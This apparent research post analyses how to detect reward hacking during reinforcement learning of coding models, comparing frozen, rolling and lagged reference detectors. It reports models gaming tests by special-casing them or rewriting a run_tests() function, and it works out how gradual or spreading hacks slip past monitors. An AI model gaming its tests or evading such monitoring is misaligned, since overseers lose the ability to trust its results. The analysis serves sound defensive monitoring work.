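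In the coding run, a trusted set from the starting checkpoint might contain only programs the model wrote correctly at the first attempt. Debugging from error messages then plays the role of the clever defence, because the trusted set has no examples of it. ARC's tolerance rule ignores reasons that account for a tiny share of the trusted behaviour. A team can stop it from ignoring a rare skill by lowering the tolerance, but if the skill is absent from the trusted set, any tolerance above zero still lets the rule leave it out.

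ARC gives reasons to pursue the approach anyway. A system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still achieve superhuman results, and in some applications it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar case for human oversight. Both reasons apply better to a finished model than to one in training. Developers run reinforcement learning to find new ways of solving problems, so unfamiliar cases are much of what they want from training.

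*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by a former ARC researcher who grew sceptical of it, extends the example. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond. The AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. No trusted case involved nanobots. The former researcher finds it hard to believe that anyone could draw a boundary that classes this defence as normal and sensor tampering as abnormal.

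Others at ARC agreed that a detector working only from examples would probably flag the nanobots. But the former researcher expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drill, while colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. Without a working algorithm to test, neither side could settle how often false alarms would occur. Experiments on language models give some indication of whether debugging during a training run is more like a different drill or a swarm of nanobots.

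ARC's proposed remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody steals the diamond, or if a defence succeeds, both sensors look right for the same reason, which is that the diamond is there. A thief has to fool each sensor separately. The detector therefore looks for where the causes of the two readings first meet, rather than checking whether the whole chain of causes is familiar. It still searches for the explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the agreement between the sensors, but that explanation must now account for each separate reading in the new case. A clever defence should pass this test, because any explanation of the separate readings has to include the defence that kept the diamond safe.

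A coding team could use the visible tests as one sensor and a hidden set of tests as the other. A program that solves the task passes both because it is correct, even if the model reached it by debugging. A program that special-cases the visible tests has no such reason to pass the hidden ones. The remedy would fail against a program that overwrites the code that runs both sets, because the tampering would make both pass. ARC mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. A more recent essay by an ARC researcher describes mechanistic anomaly detection as a whole as "mostly on the back burner" and adds that nobody has yet turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

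### Counting the alarms

Suppose a team scores 100,000 rollouts late in the run. In 40% of them, the model debugs, which it could not do at the start. It hacks the reward in 1%, and the other 59% resemble rollouts from before training. The frozen detector flags 95% of the debugging rollouts, 95% of the hacks and 1% of the familiar rollouts. Of the 39,540 resulting alarms, 38,000 come from debugging, 590 from familiar behaviour and only 950, or 2.4%, from hacking.

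A reviewer who read at random would find one hack in every 100 rollouts, so the detector makes the search only 2.4 times as efficient. Yet it could look excellent in a test that included only hacks and familiar rollouts. If each rollout scores 1 when it triggers an alarm and 0 otherwise, the AUROC would be 0.97 on that test, but 0.5 on a test with only hacks and debugging rollouts.

The result depends mainly on how many of the skill rollouts the detector flags. The table keeps everything else the same.

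| Share of debugging rollouts flagged | Alarms from debugging | All alarms | Hacks among the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38,000 | 39,540 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 21,540 | 4.4% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 5,540 | 17.1% |
| 1% | 400 | 1,940 | 49.0% |

For even half of the alarms to be hacks, the detector has to flag the new skill no more often than it flags familiar behaviour. Early in the run, when debugging and hacking might each make up 1% of rollouts, a detector that flags 95% of both raises about 2,880 alarms, a third of which are hacks. A frozen reference is therefore most useful near the start and becomes less useful as the policy learns what the developers want it to learn.

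The team could avoid the review by discarding every flagged rollout. Johnston and colleagues suggest that a team might investigate or discard training signals that a detector marks as anomalous. In this example, discarding them would remove 95% of the hacks from training but also 95% of the debugging, so the policy would have little chance to learn to debug. Subtracting reward for each alarm would also discourage debugging. It would train the policy against the detector as well, and Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used this way has to withstand a policy optimized to exploit its weaknesses. A frozen detector would keep the same weaknesses for the whole run.

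Information about which rollouts are correct therefore has to come from outside the training record. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the record cannot supply it. Suppose two runs have the same prompts, starting policy, random choices and automatic checker, but every response that passes the checker is correct in one run, while some are hacks in the other. Training depends on the checker's verdicts, not on whether the responses are actually correct, so both runs produce identical responses, rewards and updates. A deterministic monitor that sees only this record gives the same answer for both runs, so it must be wrong about one of them. A trusted set with independently checked solutions adds outside information, but only about the kinds of solution it contains.

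### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

The 95% figure for new skills was an assumption. If reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly, a detector from the starting checkpoint might flag far fewer of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of a model's weights changed by no more than 0.00001. Some of these models learned from stored comparisons between answers, which is less like the coding run. Of the two that used GRPO, one kept 68.5% of its weights and the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, kept 86.0% after more than 8,000 training steps.

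Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, left only 6 to 15% of weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the difference from reinforcement learning to the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from text it was already fairly likely to write, so it needs less adjustment. Penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point had little effect on how many weights changed.

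Changing a small number of weights can still affect many activations. The changes in these models were spread over almost all layers, and the matrices of changes had on average more than 99% of their maximum possible rank, so they could push activations in almost any direction. If each output of a matrix depends on 1,000 weights, changing a random 14% of the matrix's weights alters about 140 of the weights behind each output.

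Direct measurements of activations look more favourable to a frozen reference. *PRISM* (2026) used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column shifted to have mean zero, then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the arrangement is identical. Reinforcement learning kept it above 0.998 on three models and three kinds of input. *RL's Razor* (2025) used a variant called CKNNA, which looks at each input's nearest neighbours, and found a similarity of 0.94 to the base model. Models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task through supervised fine-tuning diverged substantially more.

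These figures don't guarantee that an old detector still works. CKA doesn't change if one model's activations are rotated or reflected, so it would be exactly 1 in the earlier example of a reversed coordinate, where the old detector flagged an honest solution. CKA also summarises a whole population of inputs, so a large change in a few of them barely affects it. Suppose the activations have 1,000 independent coordinates with equal variance, and training moves 1% of the inputs by ten standard deviations along one coordinate. CKA would still be 0.9985, although a detector that monitored that coordinate would almost certainly detect the change.

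*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) notes that GRPO can update all of a model's weights, so a direction found before training is not guaranteed to stay the same. This matters in practice, since Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe lost accuracy over the Olmo coding run.

### New skills or old ones

Anomaly detection with a frozen detector would be easier if reinforcement learning mostly made a model use skills it already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives evidence that this is true for mathematical reasoning. The experiment used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each layer had one autoencoder, trained on activations from the base model and all the later checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same direction across checkpoints.

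The changes were concentrated in the late layers. Reinforcement learning mainly raised the frequency of a small set of formatting tokens, such as breaks between steps and markers around the answer. When the experimenters added the corresponding features to the base model's activations, they recovered around 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The base model could apparently do most of the mathematics already. A frozen detector that read earlier layers might therefore raise fewer false alarms, though it could also miss hacks that show up only in the late layers. The autoencoders were trained on data from the later checkpoints, which a frozen detector cannot use.

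The evidence for new skills is weaker. The remaining 20% of the improvement may reflect something the base model lacked, or just the limits of adding features by hand. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare models. Crosscoders learn a shared set of features for two models and show which features belong mainly to one. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were almost unique to the tuned model. Reinforcement learning also produced some departures, but they were fewer and milder. Neither experiment involved a long run on difficult programming tasks, where new skills seem most likely.

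The distinction between new and old skills matters less to a monitoring team than it may seem. A model that uses a skill in 0.09% of attempts has a 59% chance of showing it at least once in 1,000 attempts, so whether the skill counts as old depends partly on how many attempts someone samples. Even an old skill may be too rare in the trusted set for the detector to accept it as normal, so reinforcement learning that only makes existing behaviour more common can still produce many false alarms.

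The best evidence against the claim that every change triggers an alarm comes from chat models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model, InfoRM, on human preferences between pairs of responses. InfoRM compresses each response into an internal summary that keeps what helps to predict the preference and discards the rest. The paper computed the mean and covariance of these summaries for responses generated before reinforcement learning, then measured the Mahalanobis distance of later responses from that fixed set.

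Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were clear outliers from the checkpoint's responses, while the trained policy's normal responses stayed close to them. Miao and colleagues flag a response if a distance that large from the checkpoint's responses would have a probability below, for example, 1% under a normal distribution. They use the share of flagged responses to track how severe the hacking has become.

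They also trained policies with a penalty for moving away from the old responses. This indirectly tests whether useful changes lie far from the reference, because if they do, the penalty should make the policy worse. For Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy on 28.2% of helpfulness prompts and the unpenalised one on 24.2%, with ties on the rest. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 39.2% and 16.3%.

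A more common penalty keeps the policy's probabilities for each next word close to the old model's, much as Polynomaly compares actions. The policy with Miao and colleagues' penalty beat the policy with this word-by-word penalty by 57.0% to 13.0% on the helpfulness prompts and by 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness. Penalizing distance from the old model apparently hinders useful learning less when the measure ignores differences that people do not care about.

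A coding team should be careful about relying on this result. GPT-4 both labelled the hacks and judged the quality of the responses. The summaries came from a reward model reading the finished text, so they contain little information about how the policy produced it. A standard reward model did not show the same pattern of outliers, so the success depended on how InfoRM compresses responses. Typical hacks in this kind of training include repetition and excessive caution. Learning to chat more helpfully is also probably a smaller change than learning to debug. To build something similar for code, the team would need many examples of better and worse programs, labelled without the faulty tests.

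### Whether the starting checkpoint is clean

A frozen reference excludes hacks learned during the run, but the starting checkpoint may already produce some. In one of the two loopholes that Deng and colleagues studied, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution but is not shown the function, so it can write its own version that always passes. In other training runs with this loophole, Qwen 3 4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts before training and hacked in about 79% after 200 steps.

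A team builds its trusted set from successes, not from all attempts, so a hack rate of 0.09% across attempts can still exceed a 1% tolerance in that set. If every attempted hack succeeds, hacks make up 0.3% of the passes when the starting model honestly solves 30% of the problems, and 1.8% when it solves only 5%. The share exceeds 1% whenever the honest success rate is below about 9%, so contamination is a greater danger on hard problems, which are also the ones developers most want to train on.

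Independent tests remove many of these cases, but may not remove all of them. Deng and colleagues also count a rollout as a hack if the program is correct but comes with a run_tests() function that would accept a wrong answer. A team that checks only whether the program works would keep that rollout in its trusted set. A small sample may also contain no hacks. At a rate of 0.09%, the chance of finding none in 1,000 attempts is 41%. During training with 256 rollouts per step, the same rate produces a hack about once every four steps, which the algorithm can then reinforce.

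EleutherAI, a research group, tried to measure such rare behaviour without collecting enormous samples. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. The group gave GPT-OSS-20b the opening words of a line of reasoning that tends to lead to cheating, and let the model continue. Each attempt that ended in an exploit counted as p/q, where p is the probability that the model would have written those opening words itself and q is the probability that the source that supplied them would write them. The average over all attempts estimates how often the model would cheat without being given an opening.

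At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion. Ordinary sampling gave 2.9 in 10,000, about 100,000 times as high, although that figure was based on only two exploits. By checkpoint 44, the estimate was 1.2% and the measured rate was 6.6%. The method failed early because the supplied openings contained reasoning about cheating from the start, whereas most early exploits seemed accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits had no word such as "exploit" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

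A low estimate from this method therefore does not prove that a starting checkpoint is clean. The change from accidental to deliberate hacking could still help a detector that uses a frozen reference. Even if the trusted set contains a few accidental hacks, a detector that reads activations during the reasoning may flag deliberate cheating as abnormal, because the model arrives at the same bad program through different reasoning. A detector that reads only the finished code would have less evidence. This is speculation, since EleutherAI did not test anomaly detectors. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning, and its prompts contained hints about how to cheat.

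Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict when hacking will take over, because the initial rate alone is a poor guide. The simulator starts from each prompt's initial rates of correct, hacked and other rollouts, and learns from earlier runs how reinforcing one of these behaviours on one prompt affects the others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Predicting from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%. A team could use such forecasts to decide when to review alarms most closely, but the simulator covers only hacks that people already know how to label.

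The team also has to decide which earlier checkpoint to freeze, because developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved a model's internal structures farther from the base model than reinforcement learning did. When reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned checkpoint, the model mostly stayed in the region where fine-tuning had left it. A reference from just after fine-tuning should therefore raise fewer alarms about general drift than the original base model would.

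A reference calibrated on the fine-tuned checkpoint inherits anything the worked examples taught, including hacks like those in Khalifa and colleagues' filtered collection. A team can save both the base model and the fine-tuned checkpoint and score rollouts against each. If only the base model's reference flags a rollout, the model may have learned the behaviour during fine-tuning, and the team can search the worked examples for it. An earlier round of reinforcement learning creates the same problem, because any hack the model learned then is already in the checkpoint that starts the next round.

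## Calibrating on the current policy

A team that chooses a rolling reference refits its detector throughout the run. Every few training steps, it records the current policy's activations on the latest rollouts, fits the detector to them, and sets the threshold to flag 1% of those rollouts. If the window covers 50 steps and the policy produces 256 rollouts per step, each fit uses 12,800 rollouts. The team does not audit these rollouts before fitting. It may keep only those that earned a high reward, but this does not filter out hacks, which also earn a high reward.

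The best argument for calibrating on the current policy is that the baseline adjusts as the policy learns legitimate behavior. In the earlier count, hacks rose from 2.4% of alarms to about half when the detector flagged 1% of the debugging rollouts instead of 95%. A detector fitted to a window full of debugging might achieve this if it still flagged most of the hacks. Harmless changes in the activations, such as a coordinate reversing its sign, also stop causing alarms once the window has refilled. The remaining alarms mark sudden departures from the policy's recent behavior. These benefits depend on hacks staying rare in the window and appearing abruptly enough to stand out.

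### A moving-window detector for game-playing agents

Researchers have already built a detector of this kind for agents that learn to play video games. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced it, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published a later version called MDX. The detector examines states, meaning what the agent observes at a given moment, such as a frame of the game. During training it works as follows:

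1. It keeps a moving window of recent states and drops the oldest as new ones arrive.
2. It groups these states by the action the policy takes in them, and computes a mean and a covariance for each action.
3. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of each new state from these distributions.
4. It puts the state in an inlier buffer if the distance is small and in an outlier buffer if the distance is large, which keeps suspect states apart from normal ones.
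5. It recomputes the means and covariances as the window moves.

Grouping by action makes the description of normal more precise. The situations in which an agent fires probably differ from those in which it dodges, so a single bell curve covering both would be very wide. A robust version of the detector replaces the ordinary mean and covariance with estimates that extreme cases barely affect.

The 2021 experiments used Atari games and three kinds of abnormal state: random noise, small adversarial changes designed to mislead the policy, and frames from other games. They compared the plain and robust versions after fitting them to data with 0%, 1% or 10% outliers. The robust version stayed accurate for most adversarial changes, but it often did no better than chance on frames from other games. Zhang and colleagues also report that MDX was effective on classical control tasks and simulated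 driving.

These experiments looked for corrupted states, whereas reward hacking usually happens in ordinary ones. When the coding model special-cases the tests, it is giving a bad response to a normal prompt. Later work on anomaly detection for reinforcement learning has targets similar to those of these experiments. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), for example, covers states the agent rarely met in training and environments that behave differently from the training environment. Grouping by action would also need to change for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. A covariance matrix for 50 coordinates has 1,275 separate entries, and most tokens would appear too rarely to estimate them. A team might group rollouts by type of problem instead.

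The detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also assumes that the first half of training contains no outliers. This assumption is reasonable when outliers come from a faulty camera or an attacker who arrives late. It is much harder to defend for reward hacking, which the policy can start learning at the first step.

Suppose the policy in a coding run suddenly learns to debug, and its debugging rollouts score far above the threshold. If the detector sends all of them to the outlier buffer and refits only on inliers, debugging never enters the baseline, so the alarms continue as they would with a frozen reference. A behaviour that changes gradually stays below the threshold at every refit and enters the inlier buffer. Filtering out the outliers therefore removes the main benefit of a rolling reference for sudden new skills and doesn't protect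 against slow hacks.

### Why slow change raises no alarm

Suppose the team gives each training step a score x, such as the average distance of its rollouts from some fixed point, and uses a running average m as the baseline. After each step it updates the baseline:

m ← (1 − α)m + αx.

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the baseline follows the score. Before each update, the detector raises an alarm if the gap g = x − m is large enough. The update closes a fraction α of the gap. If the score then rises by v before the next check, the new gap is

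g_new = (1 − α)g + v.

The gap stops growing when g_new equals g, which happens at g = v/α. If the gap starts at zero, it is (v/α)(1 − (1 − α)^t) after t steps, so it approaches v/α from below.

With α = 0.1 and a score that rises by 0.1 standard deviations per step, the gap approaches a limit of 1. After 10 steps the score has risen by 1 and the gap is 0.65. After 100 steps the score has risen by 10, but the gap is still under 1. Noise aside, an alarm set at 3 would not trigger at any point in the run, while with a frozen baseline it would have triggered after about 30 steps. With this rolling baseline, the score would have to rise by more than 0.3 per step to trigger the alarm.

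Sudden changes are easier to catch. If the score jumps by 5 and stays there, the gap is 5 at the first check and shrinks by a tenth at each later one, so the alarm sounds for five steps and then stops, even though the behaviour is still there. A silent alarm therefore doesn't mean that the problem has gone away.

Random noise in the score makes a steady gap slightly easier to detect than this suggests. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a steady gap of 1 increases the share of steps that cross the threshold from about 0.2% to 2.6%. A team that counted its alarms over a few hundred steps might notice the increase, but regularly resetting the threshold to flag 1% of recent cases would hide it.

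A sliding window behaves in much the same way. The average of the previous W scores lags behind a steady rise by (W + 1)/2 steps, so a window of 19 steps produces the same gap as α = 0.1. A longer window increases the gap, but this doesn't solve the problem if the team also refits the spread on the window, as teams usually do, because a rising score widens the spread too. With a 100-step window and the same rise of 0.1 per step, the gap is 5.05, but the trend increases the fitted standard deviation from 1 to 3.05, so the current score is only 1.65 fitted standard deviations above the average. This figure peaks at about 2.1 while the rise is first filling the window. A much faster rise can trigger an alarm during that period, but once a steady rise fills the window, the trend alone cannot put the score 3 fitted standard deviations above the average, however fast the rise.

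### When hacks enter the fitted statistics

With a rolling reference, a detector can also stop flagging a hack that never changes. As the policy produces more hacked rollouts, they become part of the data that define normal. ARC's tolerance rule has the same weakness, because it accepts any reason that is common enough in the trusted set.

The effect on the Mahalanobis distance has a simple formula. Let D² be a hack's squared distance from honest solutions, and suppose that a share c of the fitting cases are hacks with identical activations. After refitting, the hack's squared distance is

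D²_new = (1 − c)D² / (1 + cD²).

In the earlier two-coordinate example, with a squared distance of 40 and a threshold of 9.21, the hack's distance drops below the threshold at about 7.5% contamination. Making the hack more extreme raises this distance only a little, because D²_new can never exceed (1 − c)/c. At 10% contamination that limit is 9, so the detector would miss the hack however far its activations were from those of honest solutions.

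With more coordinates, hacks can escape detection while making up a smaller share of the window. With 50 coordinates, a threshold that flags 1% of normal cases is a squared distance of about 76, and identical hacks can no longer reach it once they make up 1.3% of the window. Real hacks would differ from one another, which adds to their distance. If they vary as much as honest solutions do, the average hack falls below the threshold once hacks make up about 3.6% of the window.

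The rolling detector is still useful, because it stops flagging the hack only after the hack has spread. In one of Deng and colleagues' settings, Qwen 3 4B went from hacking in roughly 0.09% of attempts to 79% in 200 steps. Suppose that the odds of hacking grew by the same factor at every step, that the policy produced 256 rollouts per step, and that each hack had the squared distance of 40 used in the two-coordinate example. With a 50-step window, the detector would flag hacks for about 130 steps, until they made up around 17% of current rollouts. It would flag about 1,100 hacks in that time, then miss the next 8,500 or so, up to step 200. A team that read the alarms promptly would have plenty of warning, provided that alarms about new skills did not make the hacks hard to find. Under the same assumptions, the hacking rate would reach 5.5% halfway through the run, after about 340 hacks,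 so it would already be wrong to assume that the first half was clean.

Robust estimates keep detecting hacks for longer as hacks become more common. The simplest method uses the median instead of the mean, and 1.48 times the median distance from the median instead of the standard deviation. The factor of 1.48 makes the two measures of spread equal for a bell curve. The table assumes that honest solutions have an average score of 0 and hacks an average of 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each entry is a distance in fitted standard deviations, with an alarm at 3.

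| Share of hacks in the window | Typical hack, ordinary estimates | Typical hack, robust estimates | Typical honest solution, robust estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 8.6 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

The ordinary estimates miss the hack when 10% of the cases are hacks, while the robust ones still detect it at 40%. When more than half are hacks, the median lies among them, and the detector flags honest solutions instead. For many coordinates, a standard method is the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the most tightly packed subset of the cases and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. The method can withstand up to about 25% contamination if the subset contains 75% of the cases, and nearly 50% if it contains half. No method that treats the majority as normal can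 withstand more than 50%. The failures on frames from other games suggest that the practical limit may be much lower, since no more than 10% of that fitting data was contaminated.

Robustness also has a drawback that matters more here than in the Atari experiments. A robust estimate excludes minority behaviour, whether it is special-casing or debugging. If debugging makes up 25% of the window and lies as far from the older solutions as the hacks in the table, its score is also 6.1, and the detector flags nearly all of it. The ordinary estimates would have accepted it at 10% of the window. A team can therefore choose how common a behaviour must become before the reference accepts it, but the same threshold applies to skills and hacks.

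### Fixed and sliding windows in drift detection

Statisticians and engineers have long studied this choice for monitors that detect changes in incoming data, known as concept drift, in systems such as factories and water networks. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes four kinds of reference window. A fixed window keeps the same sample until someone resets it, a growing window keeps its start and adds new data, and a sliding window keeps its length and moves with the data. The fourth kind is implicit in a model fitted to earlier data.

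These terms distinguish the ways a policy can change. In incremental drift, the distribution itself moves smoothly, as the score did in the running-average example. In gradual drift, old and new behaviour appear side by side and their proportions change, as when special-cased programs slowly replace honest ones. In abrupt drift, the policy changes at a single point, which is the easiest case for a sliding reference.

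ShapeDD, one detector in the survey, compares two adjacent sliding windows of equal length and records how much they differ. When one abrupt change passes through the windows, the difference traces a characteristic curve that depends only on the window length, so the detector can find the time of the change. Hinder and colleagues note that the curve loses this shape if the drift is gradual or several changes come close together.

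Window length also involves a trade-off. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports that small windows work better for sudden drift but may fail to capture gradual change, while large windows can be more accurate but may miss rapid drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) adds that small windows can cause false alarms. It also describes leaving a gap between the two windows to detect gradual drift, but the gap is hard to choose, and a poor choice misses some drifts. A badly placed split between the windows can even hide a change completely, because each window averages over time. Hinder and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this is rarely a problem in practice.

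Comparing whole windows is more sensitive than scoring single rollouts. If hacking rises steadily from 0% to 50% of rollouts over 1,000 steps, two adjacent 50-step windows differ by only 2.5 percentage points, but with 12,800 rollouts in each, that is more than four times the standard error. A test that measured hacking directly would detect the rise even with a sliding reference. In a training run, though, the team can only measure general changes in the activations. Useful learning also causes these in nearly every window, so a drift detector would almost always report a change.

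*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) implements both a moving and a fixed reference for online commerce data. The moving version compares adjacent windows, while the fixed version compares each new batch with a sample from before the drift and needs much less computation. The paper applies them to different datasets, so its results don't show which works better.

### The reference inside the training objective

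Developers face a similar choice in training itself. Many recipes subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in Polynomaly's Jensen-Shannon measure. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit its errors, so training instead maximizes the average of

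reward − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also allows an earlier checkpoint from the same kind of training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline uses the policy that generated the latest rollouts. Those experiments started from untrained networks, so they had no sensible starting model to stay close to. The penalty for moving away from the reference instead keeps training stable when the algorithm reuses a batch of rollouts for several updates. Without it, the error increased during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end.

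Other recipes keep the reference fixed for a while and then reset it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following in a sequence of runs. As the policy moved away from the reference, the penalty for doing so increasingly dominated the training objective, and updates became smaller. NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference with a more recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer, particularly when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Scores improved again after the first reset, and the final model beat the starting one by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding. A detector's frozen reference likewise becomes less useful as the policy moves away from it.

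The NVIDIA report justifies using automatic checks as rewards by describing learned reward models as prone to reward hacking. But its coding reward is the share of test cases that a program passes, and a model can pass tests by special-casing them instead of solving the general problem. The improved benchmark scores show that resets helped the model learn, but they don't measure how often it hacked.

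In principle, resets weaken the penalty's protection. With a fixed reference, the best policy gives each output y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the output's reward and β is the penalty coefficient. If training reaches that policy and it becomes the new reference, the next phase multiplies each output's weight by exp(r(y)/β) again. After i such phases, the result is the same as one phase with the coefficient reduced to β/i.

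Suppose a hack starts with a probability of 0.1%, earns 1 more than an honest solution, and β is 0.5. A fixed reference limits the hack's probability to 0.7%, however long training continues. If the reference is reset after each phase, the probability reaches 5% after the second phase, 29% after the third and 75% after the fourth. By then, the policy's KL divergence from its latest reference is about 0.45, but its divergence from the starting model is 4.6. A moving reference hides accumulated change, as the running average did.

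In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) did measure the effect on reward hacking, and their results were better than this calculation suggests. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on labels from a stronger "gold" reward model. They treated the gold model as the true reward, so they could tell whether gains in the training reward were real. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model rated higher than a reference summary.

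| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, fixed KL reference | GRPO, reset KL reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no value of the penalty weight β with a fixed reference did as well as resetting the reference, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead the policy to regions where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. After each reset, the training reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The reward model's errors on the policy's current summaries decreased only after that, so they kept training past this point before resetting the reference again.

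The advantage of resets was less clear on a broader set of instructions, where GPT-4.1 nano judged the responses. On the smallest model, resets had a win rate of 17.4%, compared with 16.9% for a fixed reference. They did worse than the fixed reference on the middle model (27.1% to 27.6%) and the largest (49.2% to 52.8%). The paper's own method, which directly penalizes large gradients and needs no reference model, beat both on all three models.

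In another experiment, a fixed reference reduced accuracy under one reward but prevented a collapse under another. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics, first with a rule that checked the answer and then with a language model as the judge. With the rule, the fixed KL penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The judge was easier to exploit, and without a penalty the policy learned to add brackets and new HTML tags that raised its score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%, while the same model trained with the fixed penalty reached 55.5%. They did not report resets for this experiment, so we don't know whether a moving reference would also have prevented the collapse.

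These training results may not carry over to anomaly detection, because a KL reference changes what the policy learns, while a detector's reference only affects which rollouts raise alarms. Better summaries after a reset do not show that a detector refitted at the same time would still catch hacks. If the developers and the monitoring team use the same saved copy as their reference, every reset in the training recipe also moves the detector's baseline. In the NVIDIA recipe, that could happen just after validation scores had fallen, and if a new hack had caused the drop, the detector would treat the hack as normal. The monitoring team can avoid this by keeping its own copy and deciding separately when to update it.

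## Choosing how far back the comparison reaches

A frozen reference gets older at every training step, while a rolling one is never more than a few steps old. A lagged reference falls in between, staying a set number of steps, L, behind the current policy. With L = 50, the detector at step 400 compares new rollouts with those from step 350. The team moves the reference forward on a schedule, without auditing the new reference first. For the first L steps, the starting checkpoint has to serve as the reference.

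### How much lag a slow change needs

Suppose again that each training step has a score, in units of its ordinary noise, and that hacking raises the score by v per step. The gap between the current policy and a reference L steps old is then vL, so an alarm set at τ triggers only if

L > τ/v.

With τ = 3 and v = 0.1, the reference must be more than 30 steps old. If the score rises a tenth as fast, it must be more than 300 steps old. A running average that closes a fraction α of the gap at each step is equivalent to a reference about 1/α steps old, because the gap levels off at v/α.

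Making the reference older than this does not bring the alarm forward. At v = 0.1 the gap reaches 3 after 30 steps of hacking, whether the reference is 50 or 500 steps old. An older reference only makes the detector sensitive to slower changes, and useful learning may be one of them. If learning raises the same score by u per step, it contributes uL to the gap. For the alarm to trigger on hacking alone but not on learning alone, the lag must satisfy

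τ/v < L < τ/u.

With v = 0.1 and u = 0.02, any lag between 30 and 150 steps works. No lag works if learning moves the score as fast as hacking does.

A lagged reference has its clearest advantage when learning finishes before hacking starts. Suppose debugging raises the score by 0.02 per step for the first 200 steps and then levels off. A frozen reference triggers an alarm at step 150 that never stops. With a 50-step lag, the gap from debugging never exceeds 1 and disappears by step 250. If hacking then raises the score by 0.1 per step from step 400 to step 500, the lagged reference triggers an alarm at step 430. That alarm stops at about step 520 as the reference catches up, so the team has to respond before then.

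A lag also delays the point at which hacks enter the trusted set. In the earlier example based on the Qwen 3 4B run, the detector stopped flagging hacks once they made up about 7.5% of the fitting cases, and the policy's hacking rate reached 7.5% after about 108 steps. A detector fitted to rollouts from L steps ago would keep flagging hacks until about step 108 + L. With a 50-step lag, it would work until about step 158, compared with about step 130 for the rolling window. At step 158, about 40% of current rollouts would be hacks.

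### Comparing policies one update apart

The shortest possible lag is a single update. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a comparison of this length as part of a method for preventing hacking. Their method decides whether an agent should learn from a new experience, meaning one action together with the reward and state that followed. It works as follows:

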